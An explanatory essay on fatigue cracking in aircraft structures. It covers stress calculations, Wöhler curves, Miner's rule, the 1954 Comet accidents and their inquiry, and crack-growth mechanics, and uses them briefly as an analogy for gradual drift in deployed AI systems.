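# Fatigue cracking in aircraft structures, and what it suggests about drift in deployed AI systems

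## How repeated small loads break metal

Metal fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own. Engineers first encountered it during the industrial revolution, in steam engines, pumps and above all railway axles. In 1842, a locomotive axle broke at Versailles and 60 people died. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) recounts this and many similar accidents. Aircraft have the same problem, and because they have to be light, they have less metal to spare.

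An ordinary strength test does not reveal fatigue. A part can pass a test at twice its working load and then break under the working load after thousands of flights. The United States Air Force accepted its B-47 bomber on the basis of a 1950 static test, which applied steady loads. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports that the Air Force lost four B-47s to fatigue within four weeks in the spring of 1958, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. This raises the question of whether an AI system that keeps learning, or storing records of its work, after release could similarly pass its tests when new and then go wrong through many small changes, none of them alarming on its own.

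### Stress in a pressurised cabin

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. One newton per square millimetre is one megapascal (MPa). The static strength of a metal is the stress at which it breaks in a single steady pull. The working load of a part is the load it carries in normal service.

An airliner's cabin holds air at a higher pressure than the air outside, so the fuselage skin stretches on every climb and relaxes on every descent. Each flight pressurises the cabin once, so engineers count it as one flight cycle, whether it lasts twenty minutes or twelve hours.

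A short calculation gives the stress. Take a length *L* of a plain cylinder with radius *r* and wall thickness *t*, and imagine a cut along it that divides it into two half-shells. The excess pressure *p* pushes the halves apart with a force of *p* × 2*rL*. Two strips of wall, each with an area of *tL*, hold them together. If σ is the stress in those strips, then 2σ*tL* = 2*prL*, and so

σ = *pr*/*t*

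This is the hoop stress, the tension that runs around the cylinder. Mechref's *Pressure Vessels* states that the formula holds when *p* is the difference between the inside and outside pressures and the wall is thin compared with the radius. The same reasoning applied to the closed ends gives a lengthwise tension half as large. A seam that runs along the fuselage therefore carries twice the pull of one that runs around it.

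In round numbers, a narrow-body airliner might have a pressure difference of 0.055 MPa, a radius of 1,900 mm and a skin 1 mm thick. The hoop stress is then 0.055 × 1,900 ÷ 1, or about 105 MPa. A common aluminium alloy for fuselages breaks at roughly 450 MPa, so this skin would easily survive a test at twice its working pressure.

The stress in a real fuselage skin differs from what the formula gives. Ring-shaped frames and lengthwise stiffeners called stringers divide the fuselage into panels. The stringers are there because the tail bends the fuselage in flight. Mississippi State University's *Special Problems in Pressurized Cabin Stress Analysis* notes that an unstiffened shell carries such bending inefficiently. The frames and stringers also take part of the pressure load, but Lockwood Taylor (1957), in *Stress in a Curved Skin Panel of a Pressurized Fuselage*, calculated that the skin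 bends where it crosses a stringer, and that the peak stress there usually exceeds the hoop stress of a bare shell.

Stress is higher at the edge of an opening because the load that the missing metal would have carried has to go around it. Engineers call this small region of much higher stress a stress concentration. In 1898 the German engineer Kirsch calculated that the peak stress at a round hole in a wide plate is three times the stress far from the hole. In the example above, the stress at the edge of a lone rivet hole would reach about 315 MPa on every flight.

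A static test hardly reveals the effect of a hole in a metal sheet. Under a single pull, the metal at the edge of the hole yields a little and passes load to the metal around it, so the sheet holds. Repeated loading deforms the same spot again and again.

### From slip to sudden fracture

Fatigue goes through three stages. A crack starts, usually at a stress concentration; it grows a little with each cycle; then it runs suddenly.

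Fatigue cracks start within single crystals. A metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, in which layers of atoms can slide over one another. This sliding is called slip, and repeated loading concentrates it in narrow bands. In 1903 two British researchers, Ewing and Humfrey, saw under the microscope that cracks begin in these bands. Slip causes damage because it does not reverse exactly, and *Fatigue of structures and materials in the 20th century* (Schijve, 2003) gives two reasons for this. The metal hardens as it deforms, so some of the shifted atoms stay out of place. Slip that reaches the surface also exposes a step of fresh metal, which oxidizes almost at once in air. Tiny ridges and crevices build up, and a crevice deepens into a crack. Nearly all of this happens at the surface, where there is no metal on one side to restrain the slip.

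Most such cracks probably stop growing, because the boundaries between grains slow them and many never get across. Andrew Halfpenny, who directs the fatigue-analysis company nCode, told the trade journalist Roper that a crack which does get through runs at 45 degrees to the load across perhaps five grain boundaries, then turns perpendicular to the load. By then the crack tip itself concentrates stress.

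Fatigue cracks in aircraft usually start at fastener holes. Schijve noted this in a lecture for AGARD, a NATO research group, printed in *Fatigue Life Prediction for Aircraft Structures and Materials* (1973). He added that fretting, the rubbing of tightly clamped surfaces against each other, helps the cracks form.

As a fatigue crack grows, it can leave fine parallel lines, called striations, on the fracture surface. Electron microscopes revealed them around 1960. Ryder mixed large and small loads in one test and found the same mixture of wide and narrow lines on the broken surface, which showed that each load cycle had left one striation. Laboratories now insert an unusual pattern of loads at intervals during a test, then use the marks it leaves to trace how the crack grew over time.

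How much of a part's life is spent starting a crack, and how much growing it, depends on the stress. Schijve writes that the start may take up a large share of the life just above the lowest stress that can cause failure, while the growth period becomes substantial at higher stresses. In both cases the damage stays small for a long time, and a crack a few thousandths of a millimetre long is hard for an inspector to see under a coat of paint.

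The last stage is brief. As the crack grows, the stress at its tip rises at a rate engineers can calculate, and less sound metal is left to carry the load. The part's residual strength, which is the load it can still carry despite the damage, therefore falls. At the critical crack length, residual strength has dropped to a load the structure is expected to meet in service, and the next load of that size breaks the part at once.

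### The stress-life curve

August Wöhler, who ran the rolling stock of a Prussian railway, was the first person to quantify how repeated loads break metal. According to teaching material from Mines Albi, a French engineering school, the railway's axles were breaking even though their designers had kept them within the elastic range, in which metal springs back after each load. People thought vibration or the earth's magnetism was turning the iron crystalline. Wöhler fitted cars with a lever that scratched the bending of the axle onto a zinc plate, and gathered records over 22,000 km of travel. The largest bending force was 1.33 times what the car's standing weight would produce. He reasoned that an axle lasts about 200,000 miles before its bearing surfaces wear out and bends that severely less than once a mile, so an axle that could survive 200,000 such bends would be safe.

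From 1860 August Wöhler published results from machines that bent, pulled or twisted specimens until they broke. In his 1870 report he concluded that a material can break under many repetitions of a stress below its static strength, and that the stress amplitude, half the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle, matters most. A steady pull added to the cycling does further harm. He proposed a safety factor of two on static strength and a further factor of two for fatigue. For riveted joints and sharp notches, he declined to give a general figure and asked for special tests.

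Wöhler printed his results as tables. Others drew the curve that now bears his name, also called the S-N curve, which plots stress amplitude (S) against the number of cycles to failure (N). In 1910 the American engineer Basquin showed that on logarithmic scales much of it is a straight line, which means that

*S*ᵏ × *N* = constant

with an exponent *k* that depends on the material and the shape of the part. Small changes in stress therefore have large effects. If *k* is 5, a stress 10 per cent higher multiplies the damage per cycle by 1.1⁵, or 1.6, and cuts the life by almost 40 per cent.

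The curve is a line through scattered points. Specimens with the same metal, shape and loading break after different numbers of cycles. Halfpenny told Roper that among a hundred components from one production line, the last to fail lasts at least twice as long as the first. He attributes this to the grain boundaries. Whether a small crack gets past one depends on the local arrangement of the crystals, which engineering drawings don't specify.

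Scatter, the variation in fatigue life among seemingly identical specimens, has misled experts. The American researcher Kommers co-wrote the 1927 book that first discussed it explicitly. But he and others later claimed that running a part at low stress for a while strengthens it, and a German paper advised drivers to break in a new crankshaft gently. A later statistical check found no such effect. According to Schütz, Kommers had happened to use naturally stronger specimens for the low-stress runs.

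For many steels the curve flattens out at low stress. Below that level, called the fatigue limit, small cracks either fail to form or stop at the first barriers, and the part appears to last indefinitely, though tests often end at ten million cycles. The curve for aluminium alloys has no such clear limit and keeps sloping gently downwards, so engineers quote their strength for a stated number of cycles. The usual explanation is that carbon and nitrogen atoms in steel settle where slip would begin and block it. Nothing blocks slip as strongly in aluminium alloys, so a little of it continues at stresses too low to cause it in steel. A designer could in principle make every panel thick enough to outlast any conceivable service, but the aircraft would be too heavy to be useful. Airframes therefore operate on the sloping part of the curve, where life is finite.

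### Adding up damage

The curve describes a part that sees the same load every time. A wing meets gusts of every size, and a cabin flies to different altitudes, so designers need a way to add up unequal cycles. The rule they mostly use goes back to the Swedish engineer Palmgren in the 1920s. It bears the name of Milton Miner of the Douglas Aircraft Company, who arrived at it again and checked it against tests on an aluminium alloy, as Miner (1945), in *Cumulative Damage in Fatigue*, reports. If a part would last *N* cycles at some stress, then *n* cycles at that stress use up the fraction *n*/*N* of its life. Failure comes when the fractions add up to one:

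*n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + … = 1

Suppose a panel would last 100,000 flights at a low cabin pressure and 60,000 at a higher one. After 20,000 flights at the low pressure and 30,000 at the higher one, it has used 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 of its life. The remaining 0.3 would allow another 18,000 flights at the higher pressure.

Palmgren offered no physical argument for the rule. He needed an estimate and made the simplest assumption available. Under it the order of the loads makes no difference, and experiments contradict this. Manson and Halford, in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, a NASA memorandum of 1985, describe the usual result of tests with two load levels: when the heavy loads come first, the part fails before the sum reaches one, and when the light loads come first it outlasts the rule. They fitted such tests with the formula

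*n*₂/*N*₂ = 1 − (*n*₁/*N*₁)^*q*, where *q* = (*N*₁/*N*₂)^0.4

Suppose a heavy load breaks a part in 1,000 cycles and a light load breaks it in 100,000. After 500 heavy cycles, half of the part's life at the light load remains under Miner's rule, but only about a tenth remains under the formula. If 50,000 light cycles come first instead, the formula gives almost the whole life at the heavy load still remaining. The difference can be explained by the two stages of cracking. Heavy loads start a crack early, so the part no longer goes through the slow crack formation that would have taken up much of its life under the light load.

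A few very heavy loads can make a part last longer. A strong enough pull permanently stretches the metal at the edge of a hole. When the pull ends, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched spot, and this compression offsets part of every later pull. Cracks then start later and grow more slowly. In Miner's terms, the overload has done negative damage, which, as Schijve points out, makes no physical sense for a part that started out undamaged. NASA tested notched specimens of a strong aluminium alloy under the same loads in different sequences, and their lives differed by a factor of about three, although Miner's rule predicted no difference.

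The strength test at twice the working load is an overload of this kind. It can lengthen the life of a structure that engineers then use for the fatigue test. TU Delft's *Design philosophies* gives this as the reason a Comet test cabin lasted about 16,000 flights when two airliners in service broke up after about 1,000.

Miner's rule also counts loads below the fatigue limit as harmless, since *N* is infinite for them, but these small loads can extend a crack once larger loads have started it. Miner attached many restrictions to his rule, but Schütz says later users, including Miner himself, ignored them. Haas (1955) warned in *Fatigue Tests and Aircraft Life Evaluation* that the standard tests on aircraft joints assumed the rule under conditions where it might not hold. The rule can fail because it represents damage with one number. Two cracked parts with the same Miner sum can differ in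 the length and shape of the crack, the stresses locked in around it and the stretched metal along its faces. Engineers still use the rule for first estimates, but rely on tests with realistic sequences of loads when the answer matters.

### Overload, fatigue and corrosion

A part breaks from overload when a single load exceeds its strength. Ductile metal generally stretches or necks visibly before it breaks this way. Fatigue fractures show almost no such stretching, which is why nineteenth-century engineers suspected that the iron had changed its nature. Striations visible under a microscope often confirm that a fracture came from fatigue.

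Corrosion is a chemical attack that needs no load. It depends on time and climate, whereas fatigue depends on load cycles, so an aircraft parked by the sea corrodes without fatiguing. Together they do more harm than either alone. Corrosion pits concentrate stress, so cracks start from them sooner, and salt water at the tip of a crack helps the metal there pull apart. Corrosion also thins the sheet. If the 1 mm skin in the earlier example loses a tenth of its thickness, its hoop stress rises from 105 to about 116 MPa. With an exponent of 5, this shortens its fatigue life by about 40 per cent, not counting the effects of pits or salt.

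## Safe life and the Comet accidents of 1954

An aluminium airframe has a finite life, so an obvious precaution is to retire its parts before they wear out. Engineers call this rule safe life. They load a specimen of the part repeatedly until it breaks, divide the number of cycles it survived by a factor that allows for scatter, and withdraw every such part from service at the resulting age:

safe life = cycles to failure in the test ÷ scatter factor

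If a wing fitting breaks after 60,000 simulated flights and the factor is 5, airlines replace the fitting at 12,000 flights, whether or not anyone has found a crack in it. Wanhill and colleagues write that under this approach, the whole airframe should reach the end of its service life with no significant cracking.

The calculation assumes that the specimen matches the parts in service, including the loads it has carried in the past. It also assumes that the test does at least as much damage per cycle as a real flight, although some loads, such as engine vibration, are hard to reproduce. Finally, it assumes that the factor covers the difference between the specimen and the weakest aircraft in the fleet, but a single test can't show whether the specimen was a strong one. All of these assumptions failed for the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, even though its maker tested it more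 severely than the regulations required.

### A cabin tested to twice its working pressure

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. To carry a paying load over a useful distance, the aircraft had to cruise above 35,000 ft, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and its structure had to be light. The pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was 8.25 pounds per square inch (0.057 MPa), roughly 50 per cent more than usual. *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) gives the skin thickness as 0.71 mm, rising to 0.91 mm around the windows, with a calculated hoop stress of 128 MPa in the thinner skin.

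British rules expressed a cabin's required strength as a multiple of its working pressure difference, P. A cabin had to take 1⅓P without permanent deformation, and it had to be designed so that the metal would not reach its breaking stress below 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. The company believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would never fail from fatigue at P. The Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, shared this belief, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Both were relying on a static test, which reveals little about stress concentrations.

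De Havilland built two sections of cabin for testing. It loaded the 26 ft front section to between P and 2P about 30 times and to slightly over P another 2,000 times. These tests were meant to prove the cabin as a pressure vessel. Fatigue tests were by then accepted practice for wings, because gusts had broken the wings of several transport aircraft unexpectedly early, but nobody required them for cabins.

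This changed after the Comet entered passenger service on 2 May 1952. In October of that year a government committee on military aircraft drafted a requirement for 10,000 applications of 1¼P, and in June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft. Both allowed for scatter by raising the test load by a quarter instead of dividing the life by a factor. If the exponent in Basquin's formula is 5, a stress 25 per cent higher does about three times as much damage per cycle, so 15,000 cycles at 1¼P do as much damage as about 46,000 at P.

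De Havilland responded in July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, by applying the working pressure, P, about 16,000 more times to the front section it had already loaded to 2P. By September, after about 18,000 applications in all, the skin had failed from fatigue at the corner of a window, starting at a small defect. The company planned for a life of 10,000 flights, or ten years, and took the result as proof of an ample margin. But it had tested only one specimen at P, and 18,000 cycles was well short of the 46,000 that the proposed rule implied.

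### Calcutta, Elba and Naples

On 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the first passenger service, Comet G-ALYV broke up in a thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta. All 43 people aboard died. An Indian court of inquiry reported the same month that the structure had failed from overstress, caused either by severe gusts or by the pilot overcontrolling the aircraft. Nobody suspected cabin fatigue at the time. When the British inquiry reconsidered the crash after the later accidents, it found no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian conclusion.

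The aircraft's low altitude supports the official explanation. It was climbing to only 7,500 ft, where even a cabin kept at sea-level pressure would carry less than half of P. Some later accounts still attribute the Calcutta accident to fatigue. The FAA study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* lists the aircraft among those destroyed by fatigue, but notes that the official cause has always been the storm. The Indian court had asked for a closer examination of the wreckage to find out which part broke first.

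The next accident happened in good weather. On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, its captain was talking by radio to another aircraft when the transmission stopped in mid-sentence. The Comet was at about 27,000 ft and still climbing. Parts of it fell in flames into the sea off Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

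British Overseas Airways Corporation, which operated the aircraft, suspended its Comet services the next day. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then listed everything that might have destroyed the aircraft: violent vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faults in the flying controls, fatigue of the wing, defective window panels and engine fire. It thought fire the most likely. Engineers modified the fleet accordingly, even putting steel plate around the turbines in case a blade came off, although no engine of that type on a Comet had ever lost one.

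The committee made no change to protect the cabin against fatigue. Fatigue seemed more likely in the wing, because cracks had just appeared in a prototype wing under test at Farnborough, and gusts load a wing many times per flight, whereas cabin pressure rises and falls only once. De Havilland's engineers also still thought the 18,000 loadings removed any doubt about the cabin. The misleading test was therefore part of the reason the repairs did not address the real cause.

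Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote to the minister that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The separate Air Safety Board warned that nobody had explained the Elba accident and that it might share a cause with the Calcutta accident, but it too recommended a return to service. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March.

Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY left Rome for Cairo on charter to South African Airways and broke up near Naples, close to the end of its climb to 35,000 ft. All 21 people aboard died. The aircraft had made 900 pressurised flights. BOAC stopped flying Comets at once, and on 12 April the government announced that it had withdrawn the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

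Both aircraft had recently passed a pressure test at 1⅓P. G-ALYP passed in November 1953, after a door repair, and flew about 470 more hours before it was lost. G-ALYY passed on 15 February 1954, less than eight weeks before the Naples accident. A cabin with a small fatigue crack can hold a third more than its working pressure, then burst at working pressure once the crack has grown.

### The water tank at Farnborough

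The government asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research laboratory at Farnborough, to investigate. The wreckage near Naples lay more than 3,000 ft down, too deep for the salvage equipment of the day. The sea off Elba was much shallower, and by the end of August the Royal Navy and Italian fishing boats had recovered about 70 per cent of G-ALYP. Most of the aircraft was still on the seabed on 18 April, when Arnold Hall, the laboratory's director, decided to test a whole Comet cabin under repeated pressure.

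The laboratory used G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights. It enclosed the fuselage in a steel tank, with the wings sticking out through watertight seals, and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. Pumps forced more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy and a burst cabin does not fly apart. If the engineers had used air, the failure would have been equivalent to a 500 lb bomb exploding, endangering the staff and destroying the evidence of where the crack began. The water around the fuselage also kept the weight of the water inside from straining the cabin.

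Each simulated flight raised and lowered the cabin pressure once, while jacks bent the wings to reproduce gusts. *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, Time's report on the opening of the public inquiry, states that the laboratory could reproduce a three-hour flight in five minutes. About every 1,000 flights, the laboratory also raised the pressure to 1⅓P, as airworthiness tests did.

The tests began in early June. After about 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin failed at a corner of the forward escape hatch on the left side. It had been through about 3,060 pressure cycles, including those before the tests, or 3,057 according to Withey and the captions in the inquiry report. It failed during a higher-pressure test, but algae in the water had discoloured part of the broken surface, so a crack must already have been open for several cycles. The inquiry judged that a few more loadings at the ordinary pressure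 would have had much the same result.

The same cabin design lasted about 18,000 cycles at de Havilland and 3,060 at Farnborough. It would probably have failed even sooner in service, because the Farnborough tank did not reproduce vibration from the engines and airflow, or the loads of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, who headed the laboratory's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in the air.

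This still left a gap between the tank result and the two losses at 1,290 and 900 flights. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. The inquiry replied that nobody could tell from one test whether G-ALYU was weak, average or strong. Experience suggested that, at stresses this high, the longest-lived structure would last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived one, and the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of little more than three.

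If G-ALYU was in the middle of that range, lasting three times as long as the weakest Comet and a third as long as the strongest, Walker's estimate of 2,500 flights would put the weakest at about 830. The losses at 900 and 1,290 flights fit this range, but both lie towards its weak end, where the inquiry expected few aircraft. Tye's objection is therefore partly justified, unless G-ALYU was stronger than average. But he could suggest no other cause, and he accepted that fatigue became the most probable explanation once investigators had ruled out the others.

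Direct evidence also showed that the cabin broke first in the Elba accident. Pieces of it had left paint and scratches across the wings in a pattern that could only have formed while the wings were still whole. The inquiry concluded only that the same cause was possible for the Naples accident. The two accidents happened at similar points in the climb, and the condition of the bodies was consistent with a burst cabin, but there was almost no wreckage from Naples to examine.

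### Why the first test cabin lasted so long

After the tank failure, de Havilland repaired G-ALYU, and the laboratory attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of its openings. The laboratory estimated from the readings that the stress at the edge of the skin was 43,000 pounds per square inch, or about 300 MPa, under the working pressure. Gusts and other flight loads brought the total to about 315 MPa, which is 70 per cent of the alloy's breaking stress. De Havilland had used a figure of about 190 MPa, which was an average over two or three inches of skin. The two figures are therefore consistent, but fatigue depends on the peak stress.

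De Havilland had a serious objection to the new estimate. If the corner carried 300 MPa at P, it should have carried 600 MPa in the company's test at 2P. The alloy breaks at about 450 MPa, yet the test cabin had survived.

Permanent stretching of the metal at the corner answers the objection and explains the long test life. In a simplified example, the stress at the corner is 300 MPa under P, and the alloy yields at 400 MPa and then stretches with no further rise in stress. In a new cabin, the stress at the corner goes from zero to 300 MPa and back on every flight. When the pressure first rises to 2P, the stress there stops at 400 MPa and the metal stretches permanently.

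When the pressure falls again, the surrounding skin squeezes the stretched corner, and the stress there drops by 600 MPa, from 400 MPa of tension to 200 MPa of compression. Each later application of P adds 300 MPa, so the corner now cycles between 200 MPa of compression and 100 MPa of tension. The stress still varies by 300 MPa, but the corner lasts longer because the peak tension is now 100 MPa instead of 300 MPa.

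The same figures show why aircraft in service did not get this benefit. At 1⅓P, the highest pressure G-ALYU had ever been under, the stress at the corner would reach 400 MPa, which on these assumptions is only just enough to make the metal yield. Real alloys harden as they stretch and do not yield at one sharp limit, so the exact stresses would differ.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report calls the effect at least a partial explanation, since nobody had proved it directly. Scatter and the construction of de Havilland's test section may also account for some of the difference. The section had fewer openings than a complete cabin and a stiff bulkhead across its open end. The windows of interest were close to that bulkhead, and the inquiry's technical advisers could not tell whether it had strengthened or weakened the structure around them.

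In November 1954 the inquiry learned that the Air Registration Board intended to require at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The British rules of 1 July 1956 then required the fatigue test to use a complete pressure cabin that had not been through strength tests. This addressed two problems with the Comet's fatigue test, the earlier overpressure and the use of only part of the cabin. Testing one cabin still could not show how much fatigue life varied between cabins, so designers also needed to apply a safety factor to the tested life.

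### What broke first

The Comet's cabin windows were rectangles with rounded corners of three-inch radius, and the first fracture at Elba was in the roof, not at a cabin window. The popular explanation for the accidents is still that the windows were square. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, lists the square cabin window among the misconceptions about the aircraft. The FAA study repeats a version of the story, although it places the Elba fracture correctly.

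Investigators found where the fuselage had failed by reasoning that the first pieces to break off would have fallen earlier along the flight path than the main wreckage. They extended the search back towards Rome, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof from above the front of the wing. It contained two openings for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation aid. The fuselage had split lengthwise along the top, through the corners of these openings, as a cylinder does under hoop stress. The Science Museum catalogues the surviving section as *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*.

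The inquiry could not be certain of the exact starting point, but thought the most probable one was near the right rear corner of the rear opening, where experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole. The hole was countersunk, meaning it widened towards the surface so that the bolt head could lie flush. According to Wanhill and colleagues, countersinking such thin metal left a knife edge in both the skin and the reinforcing plate outside it. The frame inside was also notched to let a stringer pass through, which raised the stress at this bolt, the nearest fastener.

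Withey examined a replica of the fracture surface under an electron microscope and found what was probably a manufacturing defect, extending about 1.5 mm from the hole. The bolt head would have hidden it from inspectors. Using crack measurements made later at Farnborough on another Comet, G-ALYR, he calculated a life of 1,272 flights for the Elba aircraft, which actually failed after 1,290. Fatigue lives vary so much that such close agreement must be partly luck, but it makes a small manufacturing defect a plausible origin of the crack.

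The only other possible origin of the fracture was at the opposite corner of the same opening. A crack about 5 mm long had formed in the reinforcing plate while the aircraft was being built, and factory workers had drilled small holes at its ends. Drilling removes the sharp tip of a crack and was a common way to stop one from growing. The final fracture passed through this crack, but no witness could identify any fatigue there.

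The crack in the tank aircraft similarly began at a rivet hole near the corner of the escape hatch. Only de Havilland's own test section failed at a passenger window. In each case the opening raised the stress over an area several inches wide, and a hole or defect within that area determined where the crack began. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy who gave evidence, saw little point in looking for the exact flaw that had started the failure. With stress so high around the corners, a crack could have started at many points, and he thought the remedy was to lower the general stress level.

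The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a later Comet fuselage after a test under repeated pressure. Fatigue cracks had started at its rivet holes, even though its windows were rounded. De Havilland therefore planned thicker skin as well as new window shapes for the redesigned Comet, so that the usual small flaws around rivets and bolts would not endanger the cabin.

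### Whether de Havilland was to blame

The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cohen, found that no party's wrongful act, default or negligence had caused the Elba accident. Its technical advisers considered that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for the time. The company had relied on tests because it did not trust any available method of calculating the peak stress, and the Air Registration Board had shared its confidence in the static test. However, the inquiry added that useful methods of calculation existed, and that designers should make wider use of them and of strain gauges.

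The inquiry likewise did not blame de Havilland for drilling the ends of the factory cracks. Drilling would have been appropriate if the stress had been as low as the company believed. It was inappropriate where the stress was high, but the company had not known about that stress. Nor did the inquiry blame anyone for letting the Comets fly again after the Elba accident, since neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident.

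The decision to reuse the test cabin is harder to excuse. Hall told the inquiry that the earlier overpressure might have lengthened the cabin's life. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, replied that he was aware of this but had thought the margin large enough to cover it. The inquiry accepted this as reasonable given what was known at the time.

Harper's argument holds if scatter is the only uncertainty considered. Even if the test cabin had been the strongest of its kind and the weakest Comet had lasted only a ninth as long, 16,000 cycles would have implied a shortest life of about 1,800 flights. No Comet had flown half that number when he relied on the test, and both aircraft later broke up before reaching 1,800. The same calculation does not support a life of 10,000 flights for every aircraft in the fleet. Nobody had measured how much the overpressure had added to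 the test cabin's life, although a second, unused section would have given some indication.

The FAA study is more critical than the inquiry. It calls the decision to run the fatigue test on the overloaded cabin a "significant misstep". It also argues that the Comet failed to comply with an existing British requirement that the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure be extremely remote. Aerossurance quotes this judgement but inserts the word "unknowing". The insertion is fair, because the accidents prove that the aircraft did not meet the requirement, but that alone does not make its designers negligent. The criticism of reusing the cabin is stronger, since Harper knew of the effect that made the reuse unsafe.

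A correct test would have left de Havilland with a commercial problem. Dividing the tank aircraft's 3,060 cycles by three gives a safe life of about 1,000 flights, or one year of service instead of the ten the company had planned. Dividing by nine, to cover the inquiry's whole range, gives 340 flights. Wanhill and colleagues conclude that, in general, safe life could not guarantee safety unless airlines retired major parts uneconomically early. Safe life is still used for landing gear, most light aircraft and some helicopter and military structures.

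The alterations the original Comets needed made them too heavy to be profitable as airliners. The redesigned Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the Boeing 707 made its first scheduled Atlantic crossing on 26 October. Boeing had designed the 707 to be fail-safe, meaning that if one structural member breaks, the remaining structure carries the load.

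## How fast a crack grows and how much warning it gives

Boeing began studying fracture for the 707 because of the Comet's cabin failures. In June 1955 it hired Paul Paris, who had just finished a master's degree, for the summer and asked him to make sure the new airliner's cabin would not fail in the same way. Paris admits in *A Brief History of the Crack Tip Stress Intensity Factor* that he knew nothing about fracture and was afraid to say so. He read about 120 papers in his first weeks, and only those by George Irwin of the United States Naval Research Laboratory seemed reasonable to him.

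Engineers still use two formulas from Irwin's and Paris's work. One gives the length at which a crack spreads suddenly, and the other gives how far it grows with each load cycle. Engineers use both to estimate the warning, which is the number of flights between when an inspector could first find a crack and when the structure breaks.

### Stress at the tip of a crack

An oval hole in a wide plate multiplies the stress at its edge by 1 + 2*a*/*d*, where *a* is half the hole's length, measured across the direction of the pull, and *d* is half its width, measured along the pull. This gives Kirsch's factor of three for a round hole and seven for an oval three times as long as it is wide. A crack is like an oval with almost no width, so the formula predicts nearly infinite stress at its tip and failure under any load. Real sheets hold because the metal at the tip yields, which blunts the tip.

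Irwin found a more useful measure. Close to the tip of any crack that a load is pulling open, the stress follows the same pattern, and only its overall level differs from one crack to another. That level is the stress intensity factor, *K*:

*K* = *Y*σ√(π*a*)

Here σ is the stress in the sheet far from the crack, and *a* is half the length of a crack that has a tip at each end. *Y* is a number that depends on the shape of the part and the crack, and equals 1 for a short crack in a wide flat sheet. *K* is in MPa√m when stress is in megapascals and length is in metres. Doubling *K* takes either twice the stress or a crack four times as long.

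The stress a small distance *x* straight ahead of the crack tip is roughly *K*/√(2π*x*). For a 2 mm crack in a sheet under 100 MPa, *a* is 1 mm and *K* is 5.6 MPa√m, so the stress 0.1 mm ahead of the tip is about 220 MPa.

### The length at which a crack runs

A crack runs when *K* reaches the fracture toughness of the metal, *K*c, which engineers measure by breaking cracked specimens. Rearranging the formula gives the critical half-length:

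*a*c = (1/π) × (*K*c/*Y*σ)²

With *Y* = 1, a stress of 100 MPa and a toughness of 35 MPa√m, the critical half-length is 39 mm, so the crack is 78 mm from end to end. Johnson's university textbook chapter, *Fracture of cracked members*, lists 34 MPa√m for 2024-T351, a common aircraft aluminium alloy, so the assumed toughness is realistic.

AFGROW's *Application to Fracture*, part of an online handbook for aircraft designers, compares this rule with Boeing's tests on wide cracked plates. A single toughness value fit the results well when the plates broke at less than 70 per cent of the stress at which the metal yields. It did not fit the plates with the shortest cracks, where the yielded area was large compared with the crack.

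Short cracks hardly weaken a sheet under a single pull. Johnson lists a yield strength of 325 MPa for 2024-T351, and at that stress the critical crack half-length is about 3.5 mm. A sheet with a much shorter crack yields before the crack runs, much as an uncracked sheet would, so a strength test does not reveal the crack.

For a thin fuselage skin, 35 MPa√m is only a starting point. Johnson notes that standard tests use thick specimens and that thin plates are generally tougher. When Paris asked Boeing to test skin materials in several thicknesses, the KC-135 tanker's alloy was indeed less tough in thicker sheets, but the 707's alloy, 2024-T3, was tougher. Designers therefore need tests on the alloy and thickness they will use.

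Curvature matters as well, because cabin pressure pushes the edges of a lengthwise crack outwards and strains the tips further. For a plain pressurised cylinder, Johnson gives

*Y* = √(1 + 0.52λ + 1.29λ² − 0.074λ³), where λ = *a*/√(*rt*)

and *r* and *t* are the radius and wall thickness. For a fuselage with a radius of 1,900 mm and a skin 1 mm thick, *Y* is about 1.6 at a half-length of 39 mm. The critical half-length under the same stress falls from 39 mm to about 24 mm. This formula leaves out frames and stringers, which can slow a crack or stop it.

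### Growth in each cycle

Paris applied *K* to cracks still too short to run. When he saw Irwin's equations in 1957, he reasoned that the rise and fall of *K* during each load cycle should determine how far the crack advances. By 1959 he and his colleagues had data from three independent sources on two aluminium alloys, and the growth rates for each alloy fitted the idea. Three leading journals rejected their paper, so Paris made it the subject of his doctoral dissertation.

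The resulting formula is the Paris law:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)ᵐ

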